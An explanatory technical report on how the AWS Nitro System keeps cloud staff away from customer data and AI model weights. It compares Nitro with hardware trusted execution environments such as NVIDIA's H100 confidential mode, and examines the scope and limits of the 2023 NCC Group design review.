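# The AWS Nitro System as an alternative to hardware trusted execution environments for AI workloads

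## Confidential computing and the position AWS takes

The AWS Nitro System is the hardware and software on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the servers it rents to customers through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) service. An EC2 instance is one rented server, usually a virtual one that shares a physical machine with other customers' instances. Nitro combines a small hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual servers, with cards, a security chip and firmware that AWS designed. In its design whitepaper, AWS (2024) describes Nitro as the platform beneath all instances launched since the beginning of 2018.

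AWS also presents Nitro as a form of confidential computing, which roughly means protecting data while a computer is processing it. Microsoft and Google do this for AI by running GPUs in a special hardware mode that blocks access by the cloud's own hypervisor. AWS instead tells customers that its staff have no way to access a Nitro server, including data on its GPUs. Customers who put an expensive model or confidential records on rented GPUs have to judge whether that is an adequate substitute, which depends largely on whom the data needs protection from.

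### Who can read data in use

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) classifies data as at rest on a disk, in transit on a network or in use in a processor. It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Encryption works well on disks and networks because they only store or move data, but a processor has to compute on it. When a language model answers a question, the GPU multiplies numbers that represent the prompt by the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. If either set is scrambled by ordinary encryption, the result is meaningless. The server therefore decrypts the prompt when it arrives, keeps the weights and intermediate results in memory in readable form, and encrypts again only when the answer leaves.

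Homomorphic encryption allows some computation directly on encrypted data, but the consortium rates its speed as low, and by itself it cannot show that the server carried out the right operations. In practice, the plaintext sits in memory, and IBM's *What is confidential computing?* points out that a memory dump or a compromised root account can expose it.

To read a virtual machine's data, another tenant on the same physical server would need a flaw in the hypervisor or a side channel, meaning a way to infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use. A cloud operator (a person or system that runs the infrastructure on the provider's behalf) may not need a flaw, because in a conventional design the hypervisor manages every virtual machine's memory, and whoever controls the hypervisor can copy that memory. Someone with physical access to the server could remove memory chips before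 their contents fade, or attach a device that reads the traffic between components.

Keeping the cloud provider out does not protect data from the customer's own users and software. In *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk published by Kazuya, an AWS speaker explains that once an instance decrypts sensitive data, the plaintext is exposed to users with access to that instance, the application and its third-party libraries, and the operating system. A customer administrator with full rights can read it.

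### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine, including the cloud's hypervisor, cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or change the data inside or change the running code. The Consortium's list of parties that could count as unauthorized includes other applications on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access.

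The consortium insists on hardware, reasoning that a breach in a lower layer can undo the security of every layer above it. An application cannot defend itself against the operating system that allocates its memory, nor can the operating system defend itself against the hypervisor. Putting the protection in the silicon removes most of those layers from the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly and honestly for a security guarantee to hold. The trusted computing base still includes the processor, its firmware, the software inside the TEE and the company that made the chip.

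A customer at the far end of a network connection cannot see any of this, which is why attestation matters. Attestation is signed evidence of which software a machine started with and what platform it runs on. The software appears in the evidence as measurements, cryptographic hashes that change if even one bit of the software changes. In the consortium's example the exchange runs as follows:

1. The party that wants assurance, the verifier, opens a secure channel to the machine and sends it a fresh random challenge.
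2. The machine passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component.
3. That component gathers the measurements and signs them together with the challenge, using a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and confirms that its own challenge is in the reply, so that nobody can pass off an old recording as new.

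The verifier releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, only after this. The evidence describes the machine at the moment of signing. It identifies the program but doesn't assess its quality, so the expected program passes attestation even if it has a bug.

TEEs also have limits. The consortium's stated aim is to make reading the contents of a TEE not "economically or logically viable", which is a much weaker goal than making it impossible. It expects a TEE to resist attacks that extract data from memory modules or listen on a bus, though how well TEEs do this varies between chips. It treats long invasive attacks on the chip, tampering at the factory and denial of service as out of scope. Researchers have also repeatedly found side channels in particular TEEs, and the consortium makes application developers partly responsible for closing them.

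### The H100 as a confidential GPU

TEEs began on CPUs, which is a problem for AI because model weights and prompts are on a GPU for most of the time they are in use. A confidential GPU is one running in a mode that extends a CPU's TEE to it. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support such a mode. NVIDIA opened the mode for early access in July 2023 and later made it generally available for a single GPU with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software platform for GPU programs.

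Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the H100's confidential mode needs a CPU that can run a whole virtual machine as a TEE, through AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX. The CPU encrypts that virtual machine's memory with a dedicated key and treats the hypervisor, the administrators and all attached devices as untrusted. The virtual machine configures the GPU and handles all the data before the GPU works on it, so confidential mode on the GPU would protect very little if the virtual machine were exposed.

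The CPU's protection creates a problem, however, because it also blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory. In its technical introduction to the mode, NVIDIA describes how the two chips get around this:

1. The host switches the mode on and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware wipes the chip's memory and raises a hardware firewall around it.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CPU's TEE, opens an authenticated session with the GPU, and the two agree on encryption keys.
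3. The GPU produces an attestation report. The customer's software checks the report, and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate, before it allows any program to run.
4. From then on the driver encrypts data and commands, places them in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. Results come back the same way.

The attestation depends on a hardware root of trust, a component on the chip that everything else relies on and that nobody can change later. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and certifies the matching public key, so a customer can tell a real H100 from a simulation of one. The check in step 3 matters because the untrusted host sets the mode, and one setting, meant for developers, imitates confidential operation with the security protections off.

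Data is in plaintext inside the H100 GPU, including in its memory, so computation runs at full speed. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it sits in the same package as the processor, and the firewall keeps the host out. Transfers between the CPU and GPU are slower, at roughly 4 gigabytes per second in NVIDIA's measurements. At that rate, filling the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes about 20 seconds. This delay matters little for a model that loads once and then answers questions for days, but it will noticeably slow a job that keeps moving large amounts of data in and out.

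The trusted computing base of this arrangement excludes the cloud's hypervisor and staff but is still sizable. It contains the CPU and its firmware, the GPU and its firmware, NVIDIA's driver and whatever the customer runs in the virtual machine. Much of the NVIDIA part is closed, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the design from patents, intercepted messages and the driver code NVIDIA has published. They say the lack of public specifications makes the design's security harder to judge.

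Other clouds already offer GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Azure was the first to offer it on the H100, as Su reported in *Now in General Availability*, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now also lists the H200, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with the RTX Pro 6000 on Google Cloud. AWS rents out the same GPU, but in pass-through mode, in which Nitro connects the GPU directly to the customer's instance, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 G7e instances*. AWS's page on its confidential computing capabilities lists Nitro, memory encryption and attestation, but no GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode.

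### Two definitions

Whether AWS's approach counts as confidential computing depends on the definition. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines the term as protecting data during processing by running the computation inside a TEE that is both hardware-based and attested. The consortium added the word "attested" in a November 2022 revision. The definition does not require encryption, and it allows the TEE to be in a GPU or a network card as well as a CPU, but it excludes TEEs whose root of trust is only software. Microsoft, a founding member of the consortium, adopts this definition for Azure, and NVIDIA uses it to argue that the H100 qualifies.

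AWS's *Confidential computing*, a blog post from about 2021, defines the term as the use of "specialized hardware and associated firmware" to protect customer code and data from outside access during processing. This definition is broader than the Confidential Computing Consortium's because it mentions neither a trusted execution environment nor attestation. A server design that keeps outsiders away can therefore qualify even if a hypervisor does the isolating, and an instance can count as confidential even if the customer has verified nothing about it. Whether Nitro also satisfies the consortium's wording is disputed.

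AWS does not regard hardware as decisive. Matt Wilson, an AWS vice president, argued at the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit that software-based and hardware-based environments are not opposites. According to the blog that carries the Confidential Computing Consortium's *$91,000 in Grants*, he reasoned that every real system mixes the two and that software ultimately carries out all attestation, so customers should demand rigorous proof that the software is sound. The amount of firmware in an H100 gives this argument some support. But the trusted computing base still differs, because a TEE lets the customer exclude the cloud's hypervisor, whereas a customer on an ordinary Nitro instance relies on it.

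### The operator and the customer's own staff

AWS describes two dimensions of confidential computing. The AWS speaker in Kazuya's transcript summarized them by saying that customers want to protect data "from us and from themselves". The first dimension is protection from the cloud operator. The second is protection on the customer's side, for customers who want to keep especially sensitive code and data away from their own staff and the rest of their software, or for several organizations that want to compute on shared data without showing it to each other.

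Every Nitro instance protects customer data from AWS, the operator, without the customer doing anything. Customers have to set up protection from their own administrators. They can use a Nitro Enclave, an isolated virtual machine that takes CPU and memory from the customer's own instance and has no network, disk or GPU. They can also build an instance that their administrators cannot enter, the approach in AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*.

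In the blog post that introduced the two dimensions, AWS writes that an enclave has the same level of protection from the cloud operator as a normal Nitro instance. The enclave adds attestation and a barrier against access from the customer's side. For example, a company that licenses its model to a hospital and runs it in the hospital's AWS account worries mainly that the hospital's administrators will copy the weights, and Nitro's default protections do not address that risk.

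### The AWS argument

Put together, the AWS case for its approach to AI workloads looks like this:

- Premise 1: What customers chiefly want from confidential computing is protection from the operator of the cloud.
- Premise 2: Nitro gives no operator, whether a person or a system, any mechanism to log in to the underlying server, read an instance's memory or read its encrypted storage.
- Premise 3: The same holds for data that customers send to a GPU or an AI chip.
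- Conclusion: Every Nitro instance, with or without a GPU, is already confidential, and customers need not change their code.

In 2024, AWS explicitly extended its statement about staff access to cover its GPU instances and its own AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium (AWSInsider, 2024). On its current page, AWS calls confidential computing "always on". In the speech that launched instances with NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, AWS chief executive Matt Garman gave "enhanced security through Nitro" as a reason to run NVIDIA GPUs on AWS (Haranas, 2026).

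The conclusion also depends on how AWS defines confidential computing. Someone who believes it requires an attested TEE could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

AWS offers evidence for more than one premise. It cites its conversations with customers to support the claim that they worry most about the operator. A reader can get better evidence by listing who would gain from stealing the particular model or data.

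Most of the published material concerns operator access. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a design whitepaper, a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, a formal proof, and the AWS service terms. The whitepaper explains why operators should have no way in, and NCC Group reviewed that design from outside. The proof covers the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small part of the hypervisor on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. It addresses whether information can leak between virtual machines, so it is also relevant to the threat from other tenants. Saidi, another AWS vice president, writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. The service terms make the absence of operator access a contractual promise, which gives AWS a legal reason to keep it and gives the customer a claim if AWS breaks it.

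Premise 3 needs separate support because a GPU has its own memory, firmware and connection to the rest of the server. For this, AWS relies on how Nitro attaches the GPU. According to its blog post, the hypervisor securely sets up a direct connection between the instance and the GPU, which then exchange data without an intermediary.

According to AWS, instance memory is always encrypted on servers with its Graviton2, AMD's Milan or Intel's Ice Lake processors, and on later generations of each. This protects against a physical attacker who taps or removes the memory modules.

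Attestation mainly concerns the customer's side. Since 2025 AWS has offered it for ordinary EC2 instances, including those with GPUs, through a virtual security module called NitroTPM. The signed document shows which software the instance started with, so a model's owner can withhold the decryption key from an altered machine. It also identifies the platform as Nitro, which indicates that the general claims about Nitro's design apply to that server. The evidence for those claims has to come from the whitepaper, the review and the proof.

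## How Nitro keeps AWS staff out of customer servers

Besides a hypervisor, a conventional cloud server needs software to operate the physical disks and network cards and present virtual versions of them to each virtual machine. Providers usually run that software in a full operating system with special privileges. On the first generation of EC2, according to AWS's whitepaper (2024), this was a copy of Amazon Linux called Dom0, which ran beside the customers' virtual machines. An administrator who can log in to such a system can do a lot of damage. AMD (2018), promoting its own memory encryption, gave the example of a rogue administrator who steals credit card numbers from a virtual machine's memory with a single command.

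AWS gradually moved Dom0's work onto separate hardware. With the C5 instance type in 2017, Dom0 had nothing left to do and AWS dropped it, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*. The main processors of a Nitro server now run only the customers' virtual machines and a small hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization software in Linux. They run no management operating system that an AWS employee could log in to.

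### Nitro Cards

The Nitro Cards took over most of Dom0's work. Each card is a small computer with its own AWS-designed chip and firmware. It shares the server's enclosure and power supply but runs separately from the main board and communicates with it over PCIe, the server's fast internal connection. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards for the virtual network, for drives inside the server, and for Elastic Block Store (EBS), the service that provides disk volumes over the network. These cards encrypt storage and network data, and the keys exist in plaintext only in the cards' memory, so a program that broke out of its virtual machine and took over the main processors would not find them there.

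The main card, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server. It is also the only path between the server and the EC2 control plane, the group of AWS services that launch, stop and configure instances. Each of those services may call only the operations it needs, and the Controller authenticates and logs every call. AWS has proved mathematically that the code for reading incoming control messages has no memory-safety errors, whatever the input. The proof rules out a common way of hijacking a networked device, but it does not cover what the permitted commands do.

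The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that neither starts outgoing connections. Even logs and performance figures stay on the server until the control plane requests them. An outgoing connection from either component therefore indicates a bug or a break-in, and AWS has set up EC2 to block it and raise an alarm. This makes it harder to smuggle data out, although an attacker could still hide data in the reply to a permitted command.

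### The Nitro Security Chip and measured boot

All of this depends on the server running the firmware AWS intended. The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board under the Controller's command, and the two bring up the server in a fixed order:

1. The Controller starts from code in read-only memory on its own chip. That code measures and checks the next layer of firmware before running it.
2. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and measurements, records the results. The Controller compares them with a signed baseline.
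3. If they match, keys locked in the TPM unlock the data that the Controller needs to continue. If anything has changed, the data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service before it can host a customer.
4. Throughout this time the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset, so they cannot run any code. The Controller checks the main board's firmware and only then has the chip release them.
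5. On a server that uses the hypervisor, the Controller supplies a signed copy of it through a read-only virtual drive.

This physical TPM belongs to the server and is separate from NitroTPM, the virtual module that customers use for attestation. AWS itself makes the comparison, against its own baseline. This check protects customers from someone who tampers with a server, but it does not detect problems in software that AWS approved.

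After startup, the Security Chip continues to intercept every attempt to write to the main board's firmware. The chip is most important on bare-metal instances, where the customer's operating system runs directly on the processors, without the hypervisor that normally guards a server's firmware. On these instances, the chip prevents a customer from installing altered firmware that would remain for whoever rents the machine next.

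AWS can rent out bare-metal servers because the Nitro Cards already provide storage and networking, and the Controller can start, stop or reset the machine through a private management connection. Bare metal has an advantage for customers whose main concern is AWS itself, because no AWS hypervisor shares the processors with their data. But these customers still rely on the cards and on the firmware that the Controller approved.

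### The Nitro Hypervisor

On virtual instances, the hypervisor divides the processors and memory, connects devices to virtual machines and carries out commands such as start and stop. AWS left out almost everything else, including a shell, interactive login, network software, a general-purpose file system and drivers for peripheral devices. This gives staff nothing to log in to and removes many of the places where hypervisors tend to have bugs.

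AWS also keeps guest memory out of the hypervisor's address space, the range of memory its code can ordinarily read. The whitepaper says this makes Nitro naturally immune to L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw in some Intel processors that lets a program infer data it should not see.

Outside researchers have since tested the whitepaper's statement. They combined the Intel flaw with code fragments in the hypervisor that experts had thought harmless, and SecurityWeek reported that the resulting attack, L1TF Reloaded, leaked data from the hypervisor and from another tenant on Google Cloud. On AWS C5 instances, the attack leaked some non-sensitive information about the host but no data from other virtual machines, because the hypervisor had unmapped it. The statement therefore held for customer data, but not for the host as a whole. The researchers posed as another tenant, not as AWS staff, but their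 results are still useful independent evidence that the hypervisor does not normally keep customer memory mapped.

On most servers, the hypervisor still separates virtual machines from each other. On Graviton5 servers, the Nitro Isolation Engine does this instead, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*.

### One maintenance request

AWS staff still have to maintain these servers, and they do so through administrative APIs, which are fixed sets of commands that the servers accept over the network. The fullest public description of how a request works comes from NCC Group, whose reviewers assessed the design but not the hypervisor or the firmware. Suppose an operator needs to reset a faulty server. Based on the account by Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the request would go as follows:

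1. **Identity.** The operator belongs to a group, and the group's permissions specify which commands its members may use and on which machines. Quotas limit how many machines they can affect in a given period.
2. **Token.** A separate service issues the operator a bearer token, a digital pass that carries the operator's identity and permissions. It works only for the resources it names, and it soon expires.
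3. **Command.** The operator sends the token along with one of the predefined commands.
4. **Host's check.** The server checks for itself that the operator may do this, even though other systems have already checked.
5. **Log.** The request goes into a dedicated log in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. Refused requests go into the log too. AWS monitors it continuously for unusual patterns.

An AWS operator with the highest privileges and a valid token would pass the identity check, but a request to read a customer's memory would still fail at the command step because no such command exists. Nobody can grant permission to do this either, since permissions refer to specific commands. If the operator invented a command, the server's own check would have to reject it because it would match no function on the server.

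Redford and Kuan say the design rules out indirect ways for an operator to gain access, including running arbitrary code, installing a custom patch on one machine, moving a customer's data to another environment and using an emergency procedure to bypass the controls. Some EC2 features, such as hibernation, save the state of an instance. AWS says that dedicated agents encrypt the memory end to end for these features and that operators cannot read it.

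This is stronger than ordinary access control, where some administrator can usually do everything, and so can anyone who steals that person's credentials. On Nitro, a thief with an operator's credentials could disrupt only as many servers as the quota allows. Redford and Kuan compare the likely harm to a small hardware failure, which assumes that the commands on the list are as harmless as AWS says. The reviewers read AWS's internal design document on the commands but kept no copy, so customers cannot check the list themselves.

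The restriction makes debugging harder for AWS, which says its engineers sometimes cannot investigate a subtle fault on the production server where it appears. They then have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on special debugging hardware outside production.

### Getting new software onto a server

An insider who finds no command for reading memory could try to add one, but that would require changing the hypervisor or the firmware, and the servers accept only software that AWS has signed.

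AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the steps such a change must go through. At least one other engineer or stakeholder and an experienced EC2 engineer from a special review program review it. AWS's security team and EC2 engineers also review significant changes for security. A central service then runs automated checks that developers cannot skip, and builds and tests the software. The pipeline signs the software with a private key that nobody can use elsewhere, and a log records each use of the key. Finally, a deployment system installs the software in waves across data centers and automatically reverses an update that behaves abnormally.

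A single dishonest engineer would have a hard time getting malicious code through these controls, because they would have to deceive or recruit the reviewers and pass the checks, and they would leave a record. The automatic reversal helps less, because code that copies memory might not cause any visible fault.

The pipeline also matters because AWS can replace the hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, with almost no effect on their performance. This lets AWS fix a vulnerability quickly without asking thousands of customers to restart, but it also means an instance may run for months on several successive hypervisors without the customer noticing. AWS controls the reviewers, the signing key and the deployment system, so the pipeline guards against individuals at AWS much better than against a decision by the company.

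### From encrypted storage to the GPU

The same components handle a model's data on its way to a GPU, for example when a company loads its model weights from an encrypted EBS volume onto a GPU instance.

The volume has its own data key, which AWS stores only in encrypted form. When the company attaches the volume to its instance, the AWS Key Management Service (AWS KMS) checks that the company has authorized this and decrypts the data key. It immediately encrypts the key again so that only the Nitro Card in that server can decrypt it. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, the card holds the key in volatile memory while the volume is in use. AWS also says that Nitro cannot use a customer's KMS key without a recent authorization from the customer, which would prevent staff from quietly attaching the volume elsewhere.

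The weights arrive at the server encrypted. The Nitro Card, which appears to the instance as an ordinary solid-state drive, decrypts them and passes them over PCIe into the instance's memory. Customers can keep plaintext from the card by adding encryption in the instance's operating system. They can also create EBS volumes without encryption, but AWS's statement about operator access to EBS covers only encrypted volumes.

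Many companies would copy the weights to an NVMe drive (a fast solid-state drive) inside the server so that they load faster. These drives are always encrypted. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* says that a hardware module generates a separate key for each volume and destroys that key when the instance stops.

Prompts usually come from users over the network, and AWS leaves it to customers to encrypt the connection between their users and their instances. If that encryption ends inside the GPU instance, the Nitro network card handles only ciphertext. If it ends earlier, for example on a web server in front of the model, the cards can encrypt the remaining traffic between the two instances. The P5, P6-B200 and G7e GPU instances and the Trn2 Trainium instances support this encryption, but it does not cover traffic that passes through a load balancer.

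Once the weights and prompt are in CPU memory, the instance sends them to the GPU over the direct pass-through connection. The hypervisor can assign a whole device to one virtual machine. When several virtual machines share a device, a standard called SR-IOV makes it appear as several devices, so the hypervisor can assign one to each machine. In both cases, the hypervisor assigns the device and deals with hardware errors, but it does not handle the data.

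Pass-through sends the weights and prompts across the PCIe connection in plaintext. This avoids the slow encrypted transfers of NVIDIA's confidential mode, but someone who can physically tap the connection can read the data.

| Where the data is | Encrypted or in the clear | Main protection from AWS staff |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted EBS volume, and the network from there to the server | Encrypted | AWS KMS and the Nitro Card control the key |
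| Nitro storage card | In the clear after decryption | No command or login gives access |
| PCIe connection from the card to CPU memory | In the clear, unless the customer adds encryption | No software access, plus physical security |
| CPU memory | Encrypted on newer servers, but readable to software with access to it | The hypervisor's isolation and the lack of operator access |
| PCIe connection from CPU memory to the GPU | In the clear | Direct assignment of the GPU, plus physical security |
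| GPU memory | In the clear | Direct assignment of the GPU, plus physical security |

In 2024, AWS announced that it would extend Nitro's encryption to NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and that its Trainium2 chip would support the same "end-to-end encrypted flow", AWSInsider reported. AWS now rents out both, but its current list of confidential computing capabilities does not include such a flow. A customer who needs this encryption should ask AWS whether it works on the specific instance type and which connections it covers.

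### What memory encryption adds

AWS turns on memory encryption by default on servers with Graviton2, Intel Ice Lake, AMD Milan and later processors. The processor encrypts data as it writes to the memory modules and decrypts it as it reads. Graviton servers generate the keys internally and destroy them on restart. The Intel servers use Total Memory Encryption, and the AMD servers use Secure Memory Encryption.

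The server's CPU determines whether an instance has this protection. Installing a recent software image on an older GPU server does not add it, so a customer with valuable model weights should check the CPU model before choosing an instance type.

This kind of encryption does very little against a hostile hypervisor. AMD's Secure Memory Encryption, for instance, uses a single key, and the processor automatically decrypts data for any software with access to that memory. If the hypervisor gives itself access to a customer's memory, it reads plaintext. Some AMD-based instances also offer SEV-SNP, a TEE designed to keep the hypervisor out of customer memory.

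CPU memory encryption also does not cover the GPU's memory or the PCIe connections, so their protection from a physical attacker comes mostly from the building's security. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras, logs of staff entry and at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before anyone reaches the server floor. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on AWS enforcing them, whereas Nitro has no command for accessing customer memory, whatever permissions staff have.

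### Removing access or resisting a hostile hypervisor

Nitro and a TEE both aim to stop a cloud provider's staff from reading customer data. For Nitro, AWS builds a hypervisor with no function for giving staff access to customer memory, and then tries to make sure that only this hypervisor runs. A TEE, by contrast, is supposed to keep the data safe even if the hypervisor is malicious.

If someone got a malicious hypervisor through AWS's pipeline with a valid signature, the Nitro Controller would accept it, because it checks only that software is approved and unaltered. On an ordinary Nitro instance, the new hypervisor could then give itself access to the customer's memory and copy it. Default memory encryption would not prevent this, for the reason above. With SEV-SNP, by contrast, the virtual machine chooses which parts of its memory to share with the hypervisor, and the processor is meant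 to enforce that choice whatever the hypervisor does.

A TEE can fail to keep the cloud operator out. *WeSee* (2024) describes an attack in which a malicious hypervisor breaks SEV-SNP's guarantees by abusing the signal that the processor raises when the virtual machine needs the hypervisor's help. The virtual machine still depends on the untrusted hypervisor, and an attacker could exploit any exchange between them. Instead of trusting the cloud's hypervisor, a customer who uses a TEE trusts the processor and the code that handles these exchanges, and researchers have found serious flaws in both.

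Nitro protects well against the more ordinary threats, because a curious employee, a thief with stolen credentials or a technician under pressure to fix something quickly would find no tool for reading the data. It offers much less protection if AWS changes the software, by choice or under a government order, because the company that promises not to have access also decides what the hypervisor can do. Wilson writes in his slides that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". He lists the AWS service terms and the logging of administrative commands, along with the hardware and software, as ways of enforcing the restriction. The terms and logging are useful deterrents, but neither would physically stop a malicious hypervisor from reading the memory.

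## What the 2023 NCC Group review checked

In the last quarter of 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consulting firm, to examine the design behind its statements about operator access. John Redford and Xiang Wen Kuan wrote the report, dated April 11, 2023, and NCC Group released it on May 3 through Redford's *Public Report* (2023), a short notice on its website. AWS vice president Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that AWS commissioned the review to fulfill a pledge it had made in 2022 to give customers more evidence about how it handles their data. The review is still the main outside evidence that AWS cites for its claim that staff cannot reach customer data.

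### How the consultants worked

Redford and Kuan spent several weeks on discussions and analysis, with further planning and review over several months. They interviewed senior engineers on the Nitro team, including the lead engineer, about where the design came from, what it was for and how it constrains daily operations. AWS also showed them material over screen shares and let them read five internal documents on an AWS system.

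The most important of these was a long description of the controls that prevent operators from accessing customer content, including the trusted computing base, the administrative APIs and the threats AWS had considered. The other four covered Nitro's original security goals, the certificates that EC2 components use to identify each other, the contents of the operators' access tokens, and the pipeline that deploys new software. The Spanish edition, *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), notes that the pipeline document contained alterations, which probably means that AWS redacted parts of it.

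The consultants considered what three groups of insiders could do: operators who are allowed to use the administrative APIs, developers who write Nitro's software, and other employees, including those who assign roles to their colleagues. It was sensible to include people who assign roles, because they are sometimes more dangerous than the people they give permissions to. The consultants also looked for other ways into a server, such as an emergency login for when the normal tools fail. They concluded that operators can interact with the servers only through the APIs, and that no other employee can use those APIs.

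The NCC Group reviewers would have rejected a claim if the system's design did not support it, but a well-designed system with a serious programming error would still have passed.

### The seven claims

AWS made seven claims about its production Nitro servers. Redford and Kuan found that the architecture fully supported all of them, for the reasons in the right-hand column.

| AWS's claim | What the consultants found in the design |
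|---|---|
| 1. No AWS employee can log in to the server beneath a customer's instance. | The server has no command line. Staff cannot switch one on or install one later, and there is no exception for emergencies. |
| 2. No administrative API can access customer content on the server. | No command reveals the content, moves it somewhere readable or weakens its protection. |
| 3. No AWS employee can access customer content on the server's own drives or on encrypted EBS volumes. | The server encrypts its own drives, and no command can create a way in. Customers may still choose unencrypted EBS volumes. |
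| 4. No AWS employee can access encrypted data as it crosses the network. | Staff can neither obtain the keys nor switch off the encryption. A tamper-resistant chip protects the keys that the Nitro hardware uses. |
| 5. Access to an administrative API always requires authentication and authorization. | Short-lived tokens restrict operators to particular commands and servers. Changes to permissions go through peer review, as changes to code do. |
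| 6. AWS always logs access to an administrative API. | The log includes failed attempts, and AWS monitors it continuously for signs of abuse. |
| 7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can install code directly. | Protection starts when the hardware is made. Even someone with an operator's or a Nitro developer's access could not add unauthorized functions. |

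Claim 2 matters most to a company worried about its model weights. If claim 7 also holds, an insider can't add a new command that would make claim 2 false. But the finding on claim 7 refers only to *unauthorized* functions, so it doesn't cover one that AWS itself decides to add.

The seven claims are also narrower than AWS's usual case for Nitro. Liguori writes in the same post that no "system or person" can read the memory of an EC2 instance. None of the seven claims mentions memory, and claim 2 covers it only against attempts to read it through an administrative API. Claims 1, 3, 4 and 7 restrict what employees can do, but not what AWS's automated systems can do. Claim 4 covers network data that is already encrypted but includes no guarantee that any particular traffic will be encrypted.

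Redford and Kuan give some weight to incentives. In many companies, a few administrators end up with access to nearly everything, including the systems that control access. Redford and Kuan argue that AWS employees have no reason to want that kind of access to customer data, and that the business would suffer if they got it. This is a fair point about ordinary staff, but it is much less reassuring for a customer with the weights of a leading AI model, because a competitor or a foreign government might pay an employee a great deal to steal them. That customer needs technical restrictions that hold even when an employee has a strong incentive to bypass them.

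The consultants also report that AWS regularly tests its monitoring by having an internal "red team" play the attacker, and that the monitoring works well in these exercises. The exercises, which AWS ran itself, are the only practical testing the report describes.

### What the review left out

Redford and Kuan excluded four areas from their assessment:

- the Nitro Hypervisor, and the firmware and software on the Nitro Cards
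- the Nitro Cards themselves
- the EC2 control plane in general
- the data centers' physical environment and security

Most of the components that enforce AWS's claims are on this list. The consultants could learn from AWS's engineers and documents that no command exposes customer memory, but they did not examine the hypervisor's code, so they could not tell whether a bug or a forgotten debugging function exposes it anyway. The control plane also matters because its services send commands to every Nitro server, and an attacker who took over one of those services might not need an operator's token.

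NCC Group also did no hands-on testing or technical validation. It states that it cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it or confirm that the implementation matches the design. All of the report's claims about what Nitro does therefore describe Nitro's design.

This limit matters especially because AWS's main claims are that something does not exist. Interviews and documents are a reasonable way to find out whether AWS planned a back door, since several senior engineers would have had to hide or forget it and the documents would have had to omit it. But an opening that nobody planned will not appear in a design document, and engineers can't describe one they don't know about. Somebody has to read the code or attack a running server to find it.

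In the review, Redford and Kuan took into account how a server starts up securely and how the Nitro Cards work together, but they did not assess whether those protections would survive an attacker with physical access. They either treated that question as out of scope or left it to other work, which they do not identify.

The findings describe Nitro as AWS presented it during the review. The consultants give no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is forced into them, for example by a government order to change the hypervisor.

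The review still has value, because many real security failures come from bad design, such as a shared administrator account or a support tool that can open any customer's files. Experienced outside reviewers looked for such flaws in Nitro and found none. Their result also makes it less likely that AWS's public description omits some well-known internal route to customer data.

### How AWS describes the result

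Liguori's post accurately quotes the central finding, that the consultants found "no gaps" in Nitro's design that would undermine AWS's security claims. Liguori writes that the report "validates" the seven claims and refers readers to it for the scope and method, but doesn't mention any of the exclusions. The post's title also refers to Nitro's "confidential compute capabilities", and the text promotes Nitro Enclaves and their attestation, although none of the seven claims is about enclaves or attestation.

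Later descriptions of the review are shorter and broader. According to Kazuya's transcript of a 2025 conference talk, an AWS engineer said that AWS "validated the entire design" with NCC Group. Saidi writes that "third parties like NCC Group have independently validated our approach". In his 2026 slides, Wilson correctly calls the work an architecture review but adds that it "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". He also states in the slides that nobody can access an instance's memory and that Nitro enforces confidentiality across GPUs and other AI accelerators. A reader could easily assume that NCC Group checked those statements too.

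Other companies have repeated the stronger version. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, discuss how to run AI models without exposing weights or prompts. They note that outsiders can find it hard to verify how a provider has implemented its restrictions on operators, but write that for Nitro "this was verified by a third party". If they mean NCC Group, they are wrong, because Redford and Kuan stated that they could not verify the implementation.

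In early 2023, NCC Group examined the Nitro System's design as AWS presented it and found that the design supported seven specific claims. The review is useful evidence, but it was not a test of the product.

### Later outside reviews

There appears to be no later public review of Nitro's operator-access claims. The NCC Group review is the only outside assessment among the items that Wilson's 2026 slides present as independent validation.

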